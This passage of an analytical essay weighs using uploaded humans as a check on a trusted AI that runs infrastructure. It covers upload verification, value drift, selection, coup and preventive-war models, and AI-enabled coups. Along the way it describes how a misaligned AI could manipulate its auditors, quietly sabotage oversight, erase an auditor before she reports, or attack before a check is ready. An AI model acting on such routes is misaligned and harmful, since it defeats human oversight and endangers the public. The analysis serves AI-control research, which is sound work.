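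A compromise would be to preserve and scan brains early, keep the raw scans offline, and convert them into uploads later. Two groups could then each build an upload of the same engineer with different tools and compare the results, which would probably expose an alteration that only one group made. This would roughly double the cost of construction, and Knight and Leveson's result suggests that the comparison would miss some of the mistakes both groups made.

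Separate hardware would prevent some of the easiest attacks, but it would make the uploads much slower. If they had to use chips designed before the AI took over chip design, and chip performance had doubled every two years since, ten-year-old chips would be 32 times slower than new ones. If a given number of new chips ran an upload at 1,000 times normal speed, the same number of old ones would run it at about 31 times. Securing the power supply would be harder still. Ten million chips, which is one of the more optimistic estimates for running a single person at 1,000 times normal speed, would use ten gigawatts at a kilowatt each, the output of about ten large nuclear reactors. Whoever ran the hedge would need to own those reactors, or at least be able to keep the AI from switching them off.

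Complete isolation would also leave the uploads with nothing to judge. They could receive data through a one-way link, which would prevent the AI from reading their minds or seeing their plans but could still let in false readings and persuasive arguments. Sensors and messengers independent of the AI would reduce that risk, but their information would be slower and less complete.

Engineers do keep redundant systems apart. Knight and Leveson describe the wing-flap control system of the Airbus A310, which ran two programs on different microprocessors and disconnected itself if their outputs differed by too much. The crew could then land using backup procedures. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed. Both systems had a safe fallback for when neither program could be trusted. A grid that has come to depend on the AI may not have one, so the hedge would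 need working manual controls before a disagreement between the AI and the uploaded humans could be of much use.

Simpler software would let people check more of the emulation themselves. They could probably read and test a small program that updated every neuron using a few published equations. But they would have to give up the AI's faster shortcuts, and perhaps some of the biology that lets an upload learn. They would also still have to check the values for the synapses, which hold most of what makes the upload a particular person. A human brain has at least 250 trillion synapses, and checking one per second nonstop would take a person about eight million years.

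Inspectors could check a random sample of synapses against the original images. If somebody had altered one synapse in a million, a sample of a million would have a 63% chance of including at least one altered synapse. If they had altered one in a billion, the chance would be about 0.1%, although 250,000 synapses would still have been altered. Nobody knows whether that many alterations would be enough to change someone's loyalties.

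A living original would be the best standard of comparison. She could answer new questions alongside her upload, react to the same false alarm and say whether the upload's account of a private memory was right. But present scanning methods would kill her, so unless a gentler method appears, the testers would have only what they had recorded beforehand. They might then be tempted to compare the upload with a more detailed simulation. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), which reviews simplified models of brain activity, cautions that a simulator is a reference model and not "biological ground truth". Close agreement between the upload and the simulator would be even less reassuring if the trusted AI had also written the simulator.

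Even a living original would be a slow and temporary check on her upload. The two would have different experiences from the first day, so ordinary differences between them would accumulate along with any faults. To keep the comparison fair, the upload would have to spend much of her time at normal speed in surroundings like the original's, and during that time she couldn't do the work that required an upload.

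## Whether uploaded humans would stay trustworthy

The uploaded engineer could be the same woman her colleagues knew and still be wrong for this role. Eon Systems claims that "a digital human is aligned by definition", but that is true only if being aligned just means having human motives. The hedge needs someone who will protect millions of strangers from a failed AI and then give back whatever power she used to do it, which many people wouldn't do.

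### Human motives and other people's interests

Roger Dearnaley, in *3. Uploading* (2023), calls it a dangerous mistake to assume that having human values makes people aligned with them. If people were aligned with one another, they wouldn't have created locks or police. Dearnaley accepts that most people have a conscience and a sense of fairness, but argues that a fully aligned agent would have no interests of its own and would want to survive only to keep helping, a standard that even very good parents don't meet.

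The hedge could work even if uploads were less than fully trustworthy. Carlsmith suggests that people are tolerably safe largely because society limits what any one of them can do. Dearnaley's stronger point is that uploading removes this protection, because uploads could run faster than the people checking on them, copy themselves and perhaps make themselves smarter. He thinks that even a very moral person with these advantages might end up running everyone else's life. His remedy is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload, so he considers aligned AI the solution to the problem of uploading, not the reverse.

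For the hedge, that remedy is close to circular. The trusted AI could police the uploads while it worked, but the policing would stop when the AI failed, just as the uploads were taking over the grid. Somebody who had subverted the AI could also use its police powers to lock up the uploads before they could take over. Any check on the uploads would therefore have to work without the AI.

Supporters of uploading as a route to safe AI make a more careful argument than Eon's. They say a copy of you would probably care about you, at least a little, and some people's copies would willingly act on their behalf. Some of these supporters doubt that there is a single set of human values to align AI with, so they would rather give each person a faithful agent and let the agents work out their differences. That is reassuring for people with copies, but under the hedge, a small number of uploads would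 guard billions of people who had none.

Critics reply that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history and that uploading would allow larger differences than ever. Somebody with a private server could do anything to the people on it without anyone outside finding out, and the victims would have no way to rebel. Supporters answer that there would be more than ten uploads at first, and eventually perhaps everyone would be uploaded, so the decent majority could band together against the dangerous few as people do now. This works only if the majority have speed and hardware similar to those of the few, which they wouldn't if the hedge kept a small team running a thousand times faster than everybody else.

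### How a trustworthy person might change

Psychologists have good evidence on how much people change in an ordinary lifetime. *The Rank-Order Consistency of Personality Traits From Childhood to Old Age* (Roberts and DelVecchio, 2000) combined 152 studies that had tested the same people more than once, to see how well a person's rank on a trait such as caution predicted their rank about seven years later. The correlation was 0.54 for people of university age, 0.64 at 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70, where 1 would mean that nobody's rank changed. Measurement error lowers these correlations, so middle-aged people are steadier than 0.74 suggests. On this evidence, a 55-year-old would be safer to upload than a 25-year-old.

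But at a speed-up of 1,000, seven years pass in about two and a half days, and nobody has ever tested a person who had lived for three centuries. The correlations also can't reveal a change that everyone shares. If a whole team of uploads grew more contemptuous of slower people, their ranks within the team could stay the same.

Uploads could come to feel contempt for ordinary humans, because their speed would isolate them. A ten-minute phone call with her sister would take the engineer a week of her own time, most of it spent waiting for the next word. She could write letters, but she would live almost entirely among other fast uploads and hear only their opinions in conversation. Crews who spend the winter in Antarctica experience a milder isolation, but it lasts only months and they expect to go home.

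An uploaded human might also change herself on purpose. She might turn down her fear to think clearly during a blackout, leave it down because that worked, and later turn down her boredom too. Each change would be sensible, but fear may have been what made her hesitate to attack a data centre on weak evidence, and she would decide on the next change while already feeling less of it. Operators could forbid such changes, but she would then have to stay as she was while the AI she watched kept improving.

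New situations could make an uploaded person less trustworthy even if she hadn't changed at all. Machine-learning systems often behave well on cases like those they trained on and badly elsewhere, and some people who work on AI safety suspect that human values have the same weakness. Suppose the trusted AI tells her that its million running copies can suffer. She would have to decide whether she may pause them, whether she may delete them if she keeps a backup, and whether it matters if she never means to restart it. Her moral instincts developed in a world without such questions, so her answers may be close to arbitrary. An AI that wanted to manipulate her could choose which questions to raise. It could also check its progress by seeing whether she agreed with it, while she would have no equally simple way to check whether its arguments were honest.

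People have some protection against this. A theory that requires killing a whole class of people may sound convincing and still feel wrong, and careful reasoning sometimes corrects a bad instinct. But instinct and reasoning can fail together, such as when somebody badly wants a conclusion to be true. One suggestion is to keep uploads in a familiar virtual town with friends and little contact with powerful outsiders. Their judgement would probably stay sound for longer there, but they would make poor guards because they would be cut off from most of what they were supposed to judge.

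### What power does to people

Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), had volunteers act as leaders and divide real money between themselves and their followers. Leaders could raise their own share by choosing options that shrank the group's total. In the first experiment, with 478 participants, leaders chose these options more often when they had more followers and when they had more discretion. The second experiment, with 240 participants, followed leaders over time. The more honest leaders behaved better at first, but their honesty didn't protect them from the effect of power.

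DeCelles and colleagues reported more hopeful results in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?* (2012), based on a survey of working adults and a laboratory experiment. People who cared a great deal about being moral acted less selfishly when they felt powerful, while people who cared little acted more selfishly. So the evidence is mixed on whether choosing a good person is enough. It also comes from situations very different from an uploaded human's, since the leaders in the experiments had power over small sums for a short time and knew that researchers were recording what they did.

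*Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026) disputes the usual lesson from history's larger examples, that power corrupts. The essay argues that past rulers never held power securely. They feared rivals and death, flatterers misinformed them, and they needed other people's labour. One Soviet party chief, for example, promised Khrushchev that he would triple meat production, then crippled it for years by slaughtering too many animals. According to the essay, a ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals and could learn the truth by asking, and most people in that position would become better over time. It puts the chance of a truly horrible outcome at 1–10% for the people most likely to gain such power, but calls this estimate very uncertain.

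Even if the essay is right, the uploaded humans' conditions would be much more like the insecure ones it blames for making rulers worse. They would be guarding against something more capable than themselves, on computers that somebody else could switch off, with an adviser they had good reason not to believe.

### Copies that accept deletion

Many of these changes take time, so one answer is to use each copy only briefly. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, thought that running brief copies of a worker saved at her best might multiply output severalfold on short tasks. Suppose operators save an engineer's state when she has slept well and just read the files. Whenever an hour's work comes up, they start a copy, take the result, delete the copy and give its chips to a fresh one, so no working copy is ever tired or bored. Operators could also teach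 a million copies in slightly different ways, keep whichever learned best, delete the others and repeat the process with the winner.

All this depends on copies not trying to escape deletion. Shulman uses the term "superorganism" for a group of copies who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He thought some existing people would be suitable to copy. Someone who believes that survival depends on psychological continuity may regard being replaced by a copy saved the night before as no worse than forgetting an evening out. In a 2009 survey Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere. Other people might accept deletion as a soldier accepts the risk of death, especially if another copy could take up their plans.

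In an open market, these uploads would tend to displace the rest. People would keep making copies until an upload's wages barely covered the rent on its chips, and then a group that was even slightly more productive could outbid the others for hardware. Suppose, for illustration, that deletable uploads start as 1% of the population and their ratio to other uploads grows by 10% a month. They would make up half the population after about four years and 99% after about eight.

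Competition could threaten the values the hedge was meant to preserve even if nobody turned cruel. Uploads who want time off, object to dying at the end of a shift, or refuse a modification that might change their character would become too expensive to run. Shulman feared that competition could force the spread of changes that raised productivity but risked madness or altered values, until the result contained nothing earlier generations would have valued. He also pointed out that losing 90% of its members in a war might be no worse for a superorganism than an ordinary day of deletion and replacement. Uploads who thought this way could be reckless guards for everyone else, who would have only one life.

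A publicly funded hedge could avoid competing in the market, and its owners could fix the number of uploads and pay for their evenings off. But competitive pressure would probably return when a finance committee noticed that one team audited three times as many plans per chip as another. Shulman expected similar pressure between countries, because any country that restricted deletable copies might fall behind one that didn't.

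Yet the same willingness to be deleted could make uploads more trustworthy. Operators could put copies of one saved state through staged situations, observe their software directly, and employ only fresh copies of a state that had passed. Each copy would agree to be deleted before her values had time to change. Shulman wanted to choose, test and cultivate the first uploads carefully because their character might shape everything that came later.

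### Restarting from a checkpoint

How often to restart someone depends on how quickly she changes. In the earlier invented example, an uploaded engineer starts by accepting 10% of the AI's bad advice, and the share rises by half a percentage point for each week she experiences. At a speed-up of 1,000, different restart schedules would give the following results.

| Restart every | Time she experiences | Bad advice accepted by the end | Restarts in a year | A job that might fit |
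|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 seconds | 1 hour | 10% | 8.8 million | Keeping a hospital supplied |
| 10 minutes | 1 week | 10.5% | 53,000 | Tracing one suspicious order |
| 100 minutes | 10 weeks | 15% | 5,300 | Investigating one laboratory |
| 1 day | 2.7 years | 81% | 365 | Auditing ten years of records |

On these figures, a restart every clock day would come far too late. If she changed ten times more slowly, she would finish the day at 17% and the schedule might be tolerable. Choosing sensibly between these schedules requires measuring the rate of change, which means letting a few copies run on and observing how they change.

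A restart also erases what she learned. If one copy spends two years discovering that the AI hides purchases in maintenance budgets, the next copy won't know it. The first copy can leave notes, but if the AI had won her over, her notes could persuade the next copy too. In the simulated investment fund described earlier, language models drifted just from reading the record of a model that had drifted before them.

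But the AI would remember every shift. The operators would give it the same mind in the same state each morning, so it could rehearse its arguments without stealing a copy. It could try one argument a day until something worked, then use it again the next day. The upload could defend herself by recording each attempt for other people to read, but the AI might already have persuaded her not to.

A better schedule might keep one copy of the engineer at normal speed, living among ordinary people and following the news. Every midnight the operators would start a fast copy from her current state, which would work for a thousand days of its own time before stopping at the next midnight. After ten years, no working copy would have more than about 12.7 years of experience since the original scan, compared with 10,000 years for a fast copy that ran without a break. Each fast copy would also start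 with up-to-date knowledge and living friends, and the AI would face a slightly different person each day. However, the fast copies could still pass on their discoveries only through notes, and the 2.7 years within each shift might be too long.

Merging copies might preserve more. Dearnaley thinks copies separated by a few hours, days or even months could almost certainly combine their memories, although nobody knows how. The merged engineer would know everything her fast copies had found out, but she would presumably also believe whatever the AI had persuaded them to believe.

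It is also unclear who should decide when to restart her. If the trusted AI controlled the timing, it could erase an auditor just before she reported it. If she decided for herself, she might see no need, since people judge changes in their values by the values they hold now, and so usually approve of them. Human operators could follow a fixed timetable, but an auditor who accused the AI minutes before a scheduled restart would be gone before most of them had read the accusation. At a minimum, her reports would have to be stored where neither a restart nor the AI could erase them, and her successor would have to be able to read them. Even if she had consented to all this before the scan, that consent might not bind her copies.

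### Choosing whom to upload

In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) look to how institutions choose astronauts, judges and medical research volunteers for guidance. They propose a worldwide search for volunteers aged 21 to 65. Applicants would submit basic information and an essay, then take a deliberately long and tedious set of psychological tests. Finalists would live with one another and the researchers for as long as the project could afford. This would let the researchers see how the finalists really behaved and give the finalists a chance to change their minds.

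Feygin and colleagues want people who are happy, compassionate, independent and not much interested in power. They would exclude anyone with a conviction for violence, a significant brain injury or any of several psychiatric diagnoses, including schizophrenia and bipolar disorder. A diagnosis seems a crude guide, since it is weak evidence of whether someone would abuse power, and a charming, ambitious person without one would pass the psychiatric screen. Feygin and colleagues also favour passive people who dislike conflict. That may be reasonable for a first experiment, but an upload who dislikes conflict might give in to the AI she was meant to guard against.

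No amount of observation would settle how a candidate would behave with real power. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, another essay on Cold Takes, calls this the King Lear problem. Lear had to decide how much of his kingdom to give each daughter, having seen only how they behaved while he was still in charge. The essay is about AI, but human candidates who want to be chosen have the same reason to behave well while they are being assessed. Uploading would permit a better test. Operators could place a copy in a simulated crisis, give her what looked like control of the grid and see whether she handed it back. However, she might suspect that the crisis was simulated, and a copy who passed on her first day could fail after a year in the job.

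Suppose that 5% of otherwise suitable candidates would abuse serious power, and that the tests reject 80% of them along with 20% of the trustworthy ones. About 1.3% of those who passed would still be dangerous:

(0.05 × 0.2) / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.8) ≈ 1.3%

These figures are illustrative, but they help with the choice between one upload and many. With one person, there is a 1.3% chance that whoever controls the entire hedge is dangerous. With a hundred, there is a 73% chance that at least one is dangerous, which is worse if any member can act alone. If nine people decide by majority and their characters are independent, the chance that at least five are dangerous is about one in 22 million. Feygin and colleagues would also prefer to upload several people at once, ideally a team of AI safety researchers, in case one of them went wrong.

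A team of researchers would understand the AI better than most people, but would poorly represent the people it was protecting. Choosing candidates for skill in philosophy, as some supporters of uploading suggest, would probably produce a group with a far higher proportion of atheists than the world population, and many believers would object to being guarded by it. A random sample of humanity would have a better claim to speak for everyone, but might include nobody with the technical skill to investigate the AI. Engineers and virologists could instead investigate, while a more representative group decided whether their findings justified overruling the AI. The second group would then depend on the first for its facts, as a jury depends on expert witnesses.

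The figure of one in 22 million also assumes that the nine wouldn't go wrong together. Nine copies of one person almost certainly would, and nine different people might if they spent a century with only one another for company. Even a 1% chance of that would outweigh all the other ways a majority could turn out to be dangerous. It would be safer to restart the members at different times and let some of them live at normal speed with friends outside the group.

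## Whether the hedge would itself cause a conflict or a seizure of power

Uploading even nine well-chosen people could endanger a world in which nothing had gone wrong. They might use their position to seize power. The trusted AI might attack them, or they might attack it, even though neither had failed. Other governments might also rush to upload their own engineers if they saw that someone else's had final authority over the AI that runs much of the world.

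### Guards strong enough to take over

Armed forces that can protect a government can usually overthrow it too, while a government that keeps its forces weak may lose to somebody else. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites figures showing that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

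McMahon and Slantchev argue that the usual statement of the dilemma leaves something out. A general who overthrows a government inherits its enemies, so he has to win twice, first against the ruler and then against the threat that the ruler hired him to meet. In their model, the ruler picks a general and gives him resources. He stages a coup or stays loyal, and then the threat arrives. If *s* is the strength of his forces, *T* is the size of the threat and the ruler's own defences have strength 1, the two choices are worth

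loyalty = *b* × *s* / (*s* + *T*)

coup = *s* / (*s* + 1) × *s* / (*s* + *T*) − *c*

where *b* is how well he lives under the present ruler, on a scale where 1 is ruling in person, and *c* is what a coup costs him. The table uses two values from the paper's own plots, *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3. The strengths are illustrative.

| Strength of the guards | Size of the threat | Chance of beating the threat | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | What the guards do |
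|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 33% | 0.08 | −0.08 | Stay loyal |
| 2 | 1 | 67% | 0.17 | 0.14 | Stay loyal |
| 2 | 0 | No threat | 0.25 | 0.37 | Stage a coup |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.10 | Stay loyal |
| 4 | 1 | 80% | 0.20 | 0.34 | Stage a coup |
| 4 | 0 | No threat | 0.25 | 0.50 | Stage a coup |

A grave threat therefore does make guards more loyal. But if everybody knows how large the threat is, the ruler in the model prevents a coup at any level of threat by choosing how strong an army to give the general, though she sometimes has to leave it too weak for its job. Coups happen when only the general knows the size of the threat. A ruler who believes it is probably large hands over a large army, and if the threat is really small, the general uses the army against her.

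McMahon and Slantchev infer that coups should be most likely in peacetime, and more likely the longer the peace lasts, because nothing forces the two sides' estimates of the threat to converge. Two studies they discuss fit this inference. One, which they credit to Piplani and Talmadge, found fewer coups during wars, and the other found fewer during crises. But McMahon and Slantchev admit that nobody has measured disagreement about threats directly, and that other explanations fit the same pattern.

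If the AI deserved people's trust, the hedge would operate in a very long peace. The uploads would audit the AI, so they would know better than anyone else how safe it was. They would also have a reason to exaggerate the danger, since their hardware and authority would depend on it. If the threat was zero, guards with the values in the table would stay loyal only up to a strength of about 1.2. Guards that weak would have a 23% chance of defeating a threat of size 4 if one appeared.

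Paying the guards better helps a lot. If *b* rises from 0.25 to 0.5, they stay loyal without any threat up to a strength of 4, which gives them an even chance against the same threat. In the model, competence has no downside for the ruler but resources do. That is a reason to choose the ablest people available and limit their computers, rather than pick dull or timid candidates in the hope that they will be harmless.

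A working AI would also make it harder for the uploads to seize power. Suppose it raises the government's defences from 1 to 20 (again an illustration). Guards of strength 4 would then have a 17% chance of a successful coup, which is too low to justify an attempt even when they face no other threat. The danger might be greatest just after the hedge has worked perfectly, when the AI has failed and the uploads have beaten it. The threat would be gone, and so would the strongest defence against the uploads, who would by then be running the hospitals. The model doesn't cover this situation, because its general must decide whether to attempt a coup before he fights the outside enemy, but the last row of the table gives some idea of how tempting a coup would be.

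The uploads could also betray people by doing nothing. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear competent armies mainly because those armies can decline to defend them. A competent army often survives a change of regime, so it has little to lose by standing aside. Paine concludes that such an army is loyal only when a movement threatens everyone in the ruling elite. Somebody who had captured the trusted AI could offer to let the uploads keep their jobs, and an AI that had drifted out of alignment might offer to leave their servers alone. Giving the uploads their own reactors would protect them from the AI but might weaken their motive to protect anyone else.

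### What happens when a state sets up a rival force

Rulers who distrust their army often create another armed body outside its command, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police force. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. The uploads would counterbalance the AI in a similar way, and designers might also counterbalance the uploads by splitting them into separate teams so that each could stop the others.

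De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, tested how well counterbalancing works, using sixteen case studies and data on security forces across many countries and years. Counterbalancing made coup attempts less likely to succeed, mainly because it gave some soldiers an incentive to resist. It also made it harder for the plotters to coordinate, but this mattered less.

That moderately favors splitting the uploads into teams, provided that someone in one team would want to resist the other. Copies of one engineer might not. Teams of different people with different employers, and something to lose if the other team won, would be closer to the forces that De Bruin studied. But in her later book, she found that counterbalancing doesn't deter soldiers from attempting a coup and can provoke them by causing resentment, as Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* reports. It also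 makes an attempted coup more likely to grow into a civil war, according to Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021). A war between two teams of fast uploads could be well under way before a government had met to discuss it.

Creating a new force seems especially risky while it is being set up. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* says the book found a statistically significant link between creating a new counterweight and a coup attempt in the following year. Some of this link might run the other way, since a ruler who expects a coup has more reason to create a presidential guard. Still, officers about to lose their monopoly on force have an obvious reason to act before the new guard is ready. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) examines how dictators get away with counterbalancing despite the risk of retaliation, and starts from recent work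 showing that the success of counterbalancing depends on timing.

In the hedge, the trusted AI is in the army's position. It would already run the grid and the laboratories when engineers switched on the first uploads, and it would probably have helped build them, so it would almost certainly notice. Soldiers have careers and pride to defend, but an AI may have neither, so whether it would retaliate depends on what it wants.

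### A fight although neither side has failed

Wars destroy things that the two sides could have divided between them. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments fight anyway. One of his answers was preventive war, in which a country that expects to become weaker attacks while it is still ahead, because its growing rival can't credibly promise not to exploit its strength later. Robert Powell subsequently showed that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different explanations of war.

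Suppose the AI and the uploads divide the output of 100 data centres this year and again next year. The AI would win a fight today with 90% probability, the winner would take everything for both years, and fighting would cost each side 10. If the AI attacks now, it can expect

0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170

If the AI waits, the uploads can concede all 100 units this year, but next year's division will depend on how strong each side is then. Suppose the uploads would then have a 60% chance of winning. They could expect 60 − 10 = 50 units from fighting, so they would reject any smaller share, leaving the AI with at most 50. Peace would therefore give the AI at most 150 units over the two years. These numbers, like those in the table, are illustrative.

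| Uploads' chance of winning next year | AI's total from peace, on the worst and best terms it could get | AI's total from attacking now | What a self-interested AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 175 to 195 | 170 | Keeps the peace |
| 30% | 160 to 180 | 170 | Depends on the terms it expects |
| 60% | 130 to 150 | 170 | Attacks |

In the last row, both sides would be better off with a peaceful split of 175 to the AI and 25 to the uploads than with a war now, which would leave the uploads with an expected 10. But even if the AI took everything this year, the split would require the uploads to settle for 25 next year, when they could get 50 by fighting. They might sincerely promise to accept this, but the AI would be relying on people who had good reason to change their minds and who, at a speed-up of 1,000, would live through a thousand years before the promise fell due.

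In this example, how fast the uploads gain strength matters most. Even a purely selfish AI would have no reason to attack if the uploads' chance of winning grew from 10% to 15%, but it would have one if that chance grew from 10% to 60%.

The uploads could face the same temptation. If they could beat the AI today but it was improving faster than they were, they would have a reason to attack before they lost their advantage. They would think so fast that this period might feel like centuries of anxious discussion. In the example, uploads whose chance of winning was about to fall from 90% to 40% would attack even if the AI had done nothing wrong. A weak hedge is safer here too. Uploads with a 50% chance of winning could expect 90 from attacking, so they would do better to accept all of this year's output if offered it.

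*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib, describes the default relationship between humans and AIs as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does. Goldstein and Salib suggest giving AIs basic legal rights, such as the right to own property and enforce contracts, so that both sides could gain more from trading than from fighting. Critics of this kind of proposal reply that trade keeps the peace only while each side has something the other can't take or make more cheaply. That is a problem for the uploads, who might need a thousand times as many chips as the AI to do the same work.

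Goldstein and Salib have in mind AIs with goals of their own, so the bargaining example doesn't describe a trusted AI that really is aligned. Such an AI doesn't want the data centres for itself. If the people it serves want a hedge, it should want them to have one, and should help to build and defend it. It would count losing power to the uploads as a loss only if that was bad for people.

It is less clear that an AI with good values would behave this way. Davidson (2025) argues in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* that whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its commitment to cooperation, law and other people's freedom, and only partly on how good its long-term goals are. An AI that sincerely cared about human welfare but lacked that commitment might conclude that a team of ambitious uploads was a danger to everyone. It would then have a motive for preventive war unrelated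 to its own survival, and some people would consider it aligned until it attacked.

The AI might be right about the danger. If it honestly estimates its own chance of failing at 0.1% a year, and the chance that the uploads will seize power at 0.5%, it ought to advise people against the hedge. A misaligned AI would give the same advice for worse reasons, or would welcome the hedge and quietly sabotage it, so people can't learn much about whether an AI is aligned from its opposition or enthusiasm. They would learn more from what it did after they overruled its objections, at least if it had a chance to interfere when it believed nobody was watching.

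A drifted AI that had been waiting to act would have the strongest motive to attack before the hedge was ready. Building the hedge might therefore trigger the failure it was meant to guard against. That isn't necessarily a reason to stop, because a fight in the AI's second year, when hospitals still had people who could run their generators, might go much better than one in its tenth. But the uploads would be weakest in that early period, so someone else would have to win the fight.

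A false alarm could also start a fight that neither the AI nor the uploads wanted. The danger grows if striking first gives a large advantage, for instance because the AI can cut the uploads' power and the uploads can disable the AI's data centres. Each side then has to act quickly on a guess about what the other suspects. If both were harder to disable in a single attack, they could wait for better evidence.

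### Rival groups racing to upload

The first group to upload somebody might gain a great deal from a small lead. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* observes that even one upload could become a vast population. At a speed-up of 1,000, a team of uploads that started one month before its rivals would have 82 years of experience by the time the rivals started. Much of that time would be useless without experiments or more hardware, but the team could still do a great deal of planning.

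Governments would have a further reason to race if uploads held a veto over the trusted AI. A country whose engineers weren't among the uploads would see that another country's engineers could control its electricity supply. It might not believe that they would use this power only in emergencies, and could reasonably start its own project, perhaps in secret. While the trusted AI still worked, it could help to prevent this by detecting secret projects or enforcing a treaty against them, but it could hardly reassure a country that didn't trust it.

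People who discuss AI safety disagree about whether uploaded people could repair the damage from such a race. Some don't expect things to go well by default if everybody uploads and gets loose on the internet, even in a world without other advanced AI, because competition could settle into a bad equilibrium before humans design and enforce a better one. Others ask why the uploads couldn't design and enforce one themselves. Uploads could negotiate any treaty that biological people might, and it isn't obvious that copying and running at different speeds would make agreement much harder.

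The pessimists answer that willingness to change gives people power. Those most worried about losing their values hold back, and so lose influence each year over the rules that might have protected them. Fast uploads can live through centuries in a few months, so people who wait until the technology is safe may join a society whose values have already moved far from theirs. The optimists reply that nobody needs a complete solution in advance, only some way to slow things down long enough to think. The pessimists object that values drift gradually and without a clear warning, so people tend not to build the institutions that could slow the drift.

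The optimists seem right that uploads could reach agreements, but an agreement among uploads needn't protect anyone else, which is a problem for the hedge. Uploads could also use their speed to prepare more thoroughly than slower people for any talks about the rules, and could benefit from delay. People would probably have to agree on the rules before the first fast upload, while they still lived at the same speed and needed one another.

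Some of the rules would put those who follow them at a large disadvantage. In *Digital humans vs merge with AI?*, Nathan Helm-Burger proposes allowing a digital human to change only in ways that a biological brain can. Mishka replies that the digital human would know that breaking the rule might make her more capable by many orders of magnitude, so people would have to rely on her honour and on technical barriers. Helm-Burger isn't sure the restriction would hold but thinks it worth trying, with regulation to stop people from skipping it. In a race, the group that skipped it first would gain the most. *Two paths to win the AGI transition* therefore calls for digital humans to have a large head start over rogue AI, so that nobody has to keep giving up more of what they value to stay competitive, but the hedge would not have that head start.

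### Small groups with obedient machines

A race would also give its leaders new ways to seize power at home. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, notes that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI could replace all of them. A head of government might deploy military AI that obeyed no one else, or the head of an AI company might order a workforce of AIs to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would build it into the one after. A few executives might also keep the most capable systems for their own use. Davidson and colleagues think such a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that alignment wouldn't prevent it, since an AI can be aligned to one person.

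Perhaps the best argument for the hedge as a check on other humans is that it would put people who can refuse an order back into a chain of command from which AI had removed them. As uploads, they could refuse at machine speed. Whether they would refuse depends on who chose them. A president who made ten thousand copies of one devoted aide would have an army as obedient as any AI, and might find it easier to present as a safeguard than an AI army.

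Anyone planning a coup from scratch would probably still prefer AI to uploads, because AI would need much less computation. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company could have about 10²³ operations a second available, enough for between a million and ten billion AIs if each used as much computation as a human brain. An upload that modelled individual neurons would need 10¹⁸ operations a second, by the earlier figure, so the same hardware would run about 100,000 uploads at normal speed or 100 at 1,000 times that speed. The uploads' advantage as conspirators would be the access they had already been given.

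Uploads who used a misaligned AI to seize power might not keep it for long. A participant in the discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that anyone attempting such a coup has to trust the AI while giving up the human help that could keep it under control, so the AI can easily take over for itself. An AI could also encourage the attempt by offering one faction of uploads control over the others in exchange for a little more access, then making the same offer to their opponents.

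### Would people be better off with a human in charge?

Supporters of the hedge might accept some risk of an upload takeover because they think a human ruler is better than an AI one. In what he calls a rough research note, Davidson leans toward the opposite view. He thinks today's AI models are more patient, honest and selfless than most people, because developers reward them for seeming so, whereas evolution often rewarded humans for selfishness and cruelty. An AI that seized power wouldn't be typical, since its developers must have failed to make it cooperative, but they might still have given it decent goals.

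Davidson expects a human who seized power to be more self-obsessed than the average person, and he thinks humans are more likely than AIs to act from sadism or revenge. He also expects an AI capable of taking over to make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human would, though a human who took its advice could avoid them too. His main reservation is that future AIs will learn more from automated tasks that reward getting things done and less from people who reward kindness, so their goals could turn out nearly worthless by human standards.

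Readers who commented on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* raised several objections. One pointed out that AIs trained by trial and error often learn goals quite different from the intended ones, and argued that an AI takeover is therefore much more likely than a human one to end in human extinction. This reader added that hardly any competent person wants extinction, and that people who survive under a tyrant may one day get rid of him. Another replied that every tyrant so far has needed other people in order to rule, and that Hitler might have killed far more people if machines could have replaced them in running his state. Others thought Davidson's view would hold only if alignment turned out to be easy.

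One reader pointed out that a human tyrant has some comforting weaknesses. He sleeps, wants people to love him, has a single body and will die. An uploaded tyrant might still want to be loved, but she could run day and night, keep backups in several countries and live as long as somebody maintained the servers. She might combine an ambitious person's motives with much of the staying power people fear in an AI. In that respect, an upload takeover could be worse than the human takeover Davidson had in mind.

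Nobody can settle this comparison now, but it affects whether the hedge is worth having. Suppose, using invented figures, that the hedge would cut the chance of an AI takeover from 5% to 3% but add a 1.5% chance of an upload takeover. If the two are equally bad, the combined risk is equivalent to a 4.5% chance of an AI takeover. If an upload takeover is half as bad, the equivalent is 3.75%. If it is one and a half times as bad, the equivalent is 5.25%, and people would be better off without the hedge. Someone who agrees with Davidson should therefore demand a much safer hedge than someone who thinks almost any human ruler would be preferable to a misaligned AI.

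### Conditions for a steady hedge

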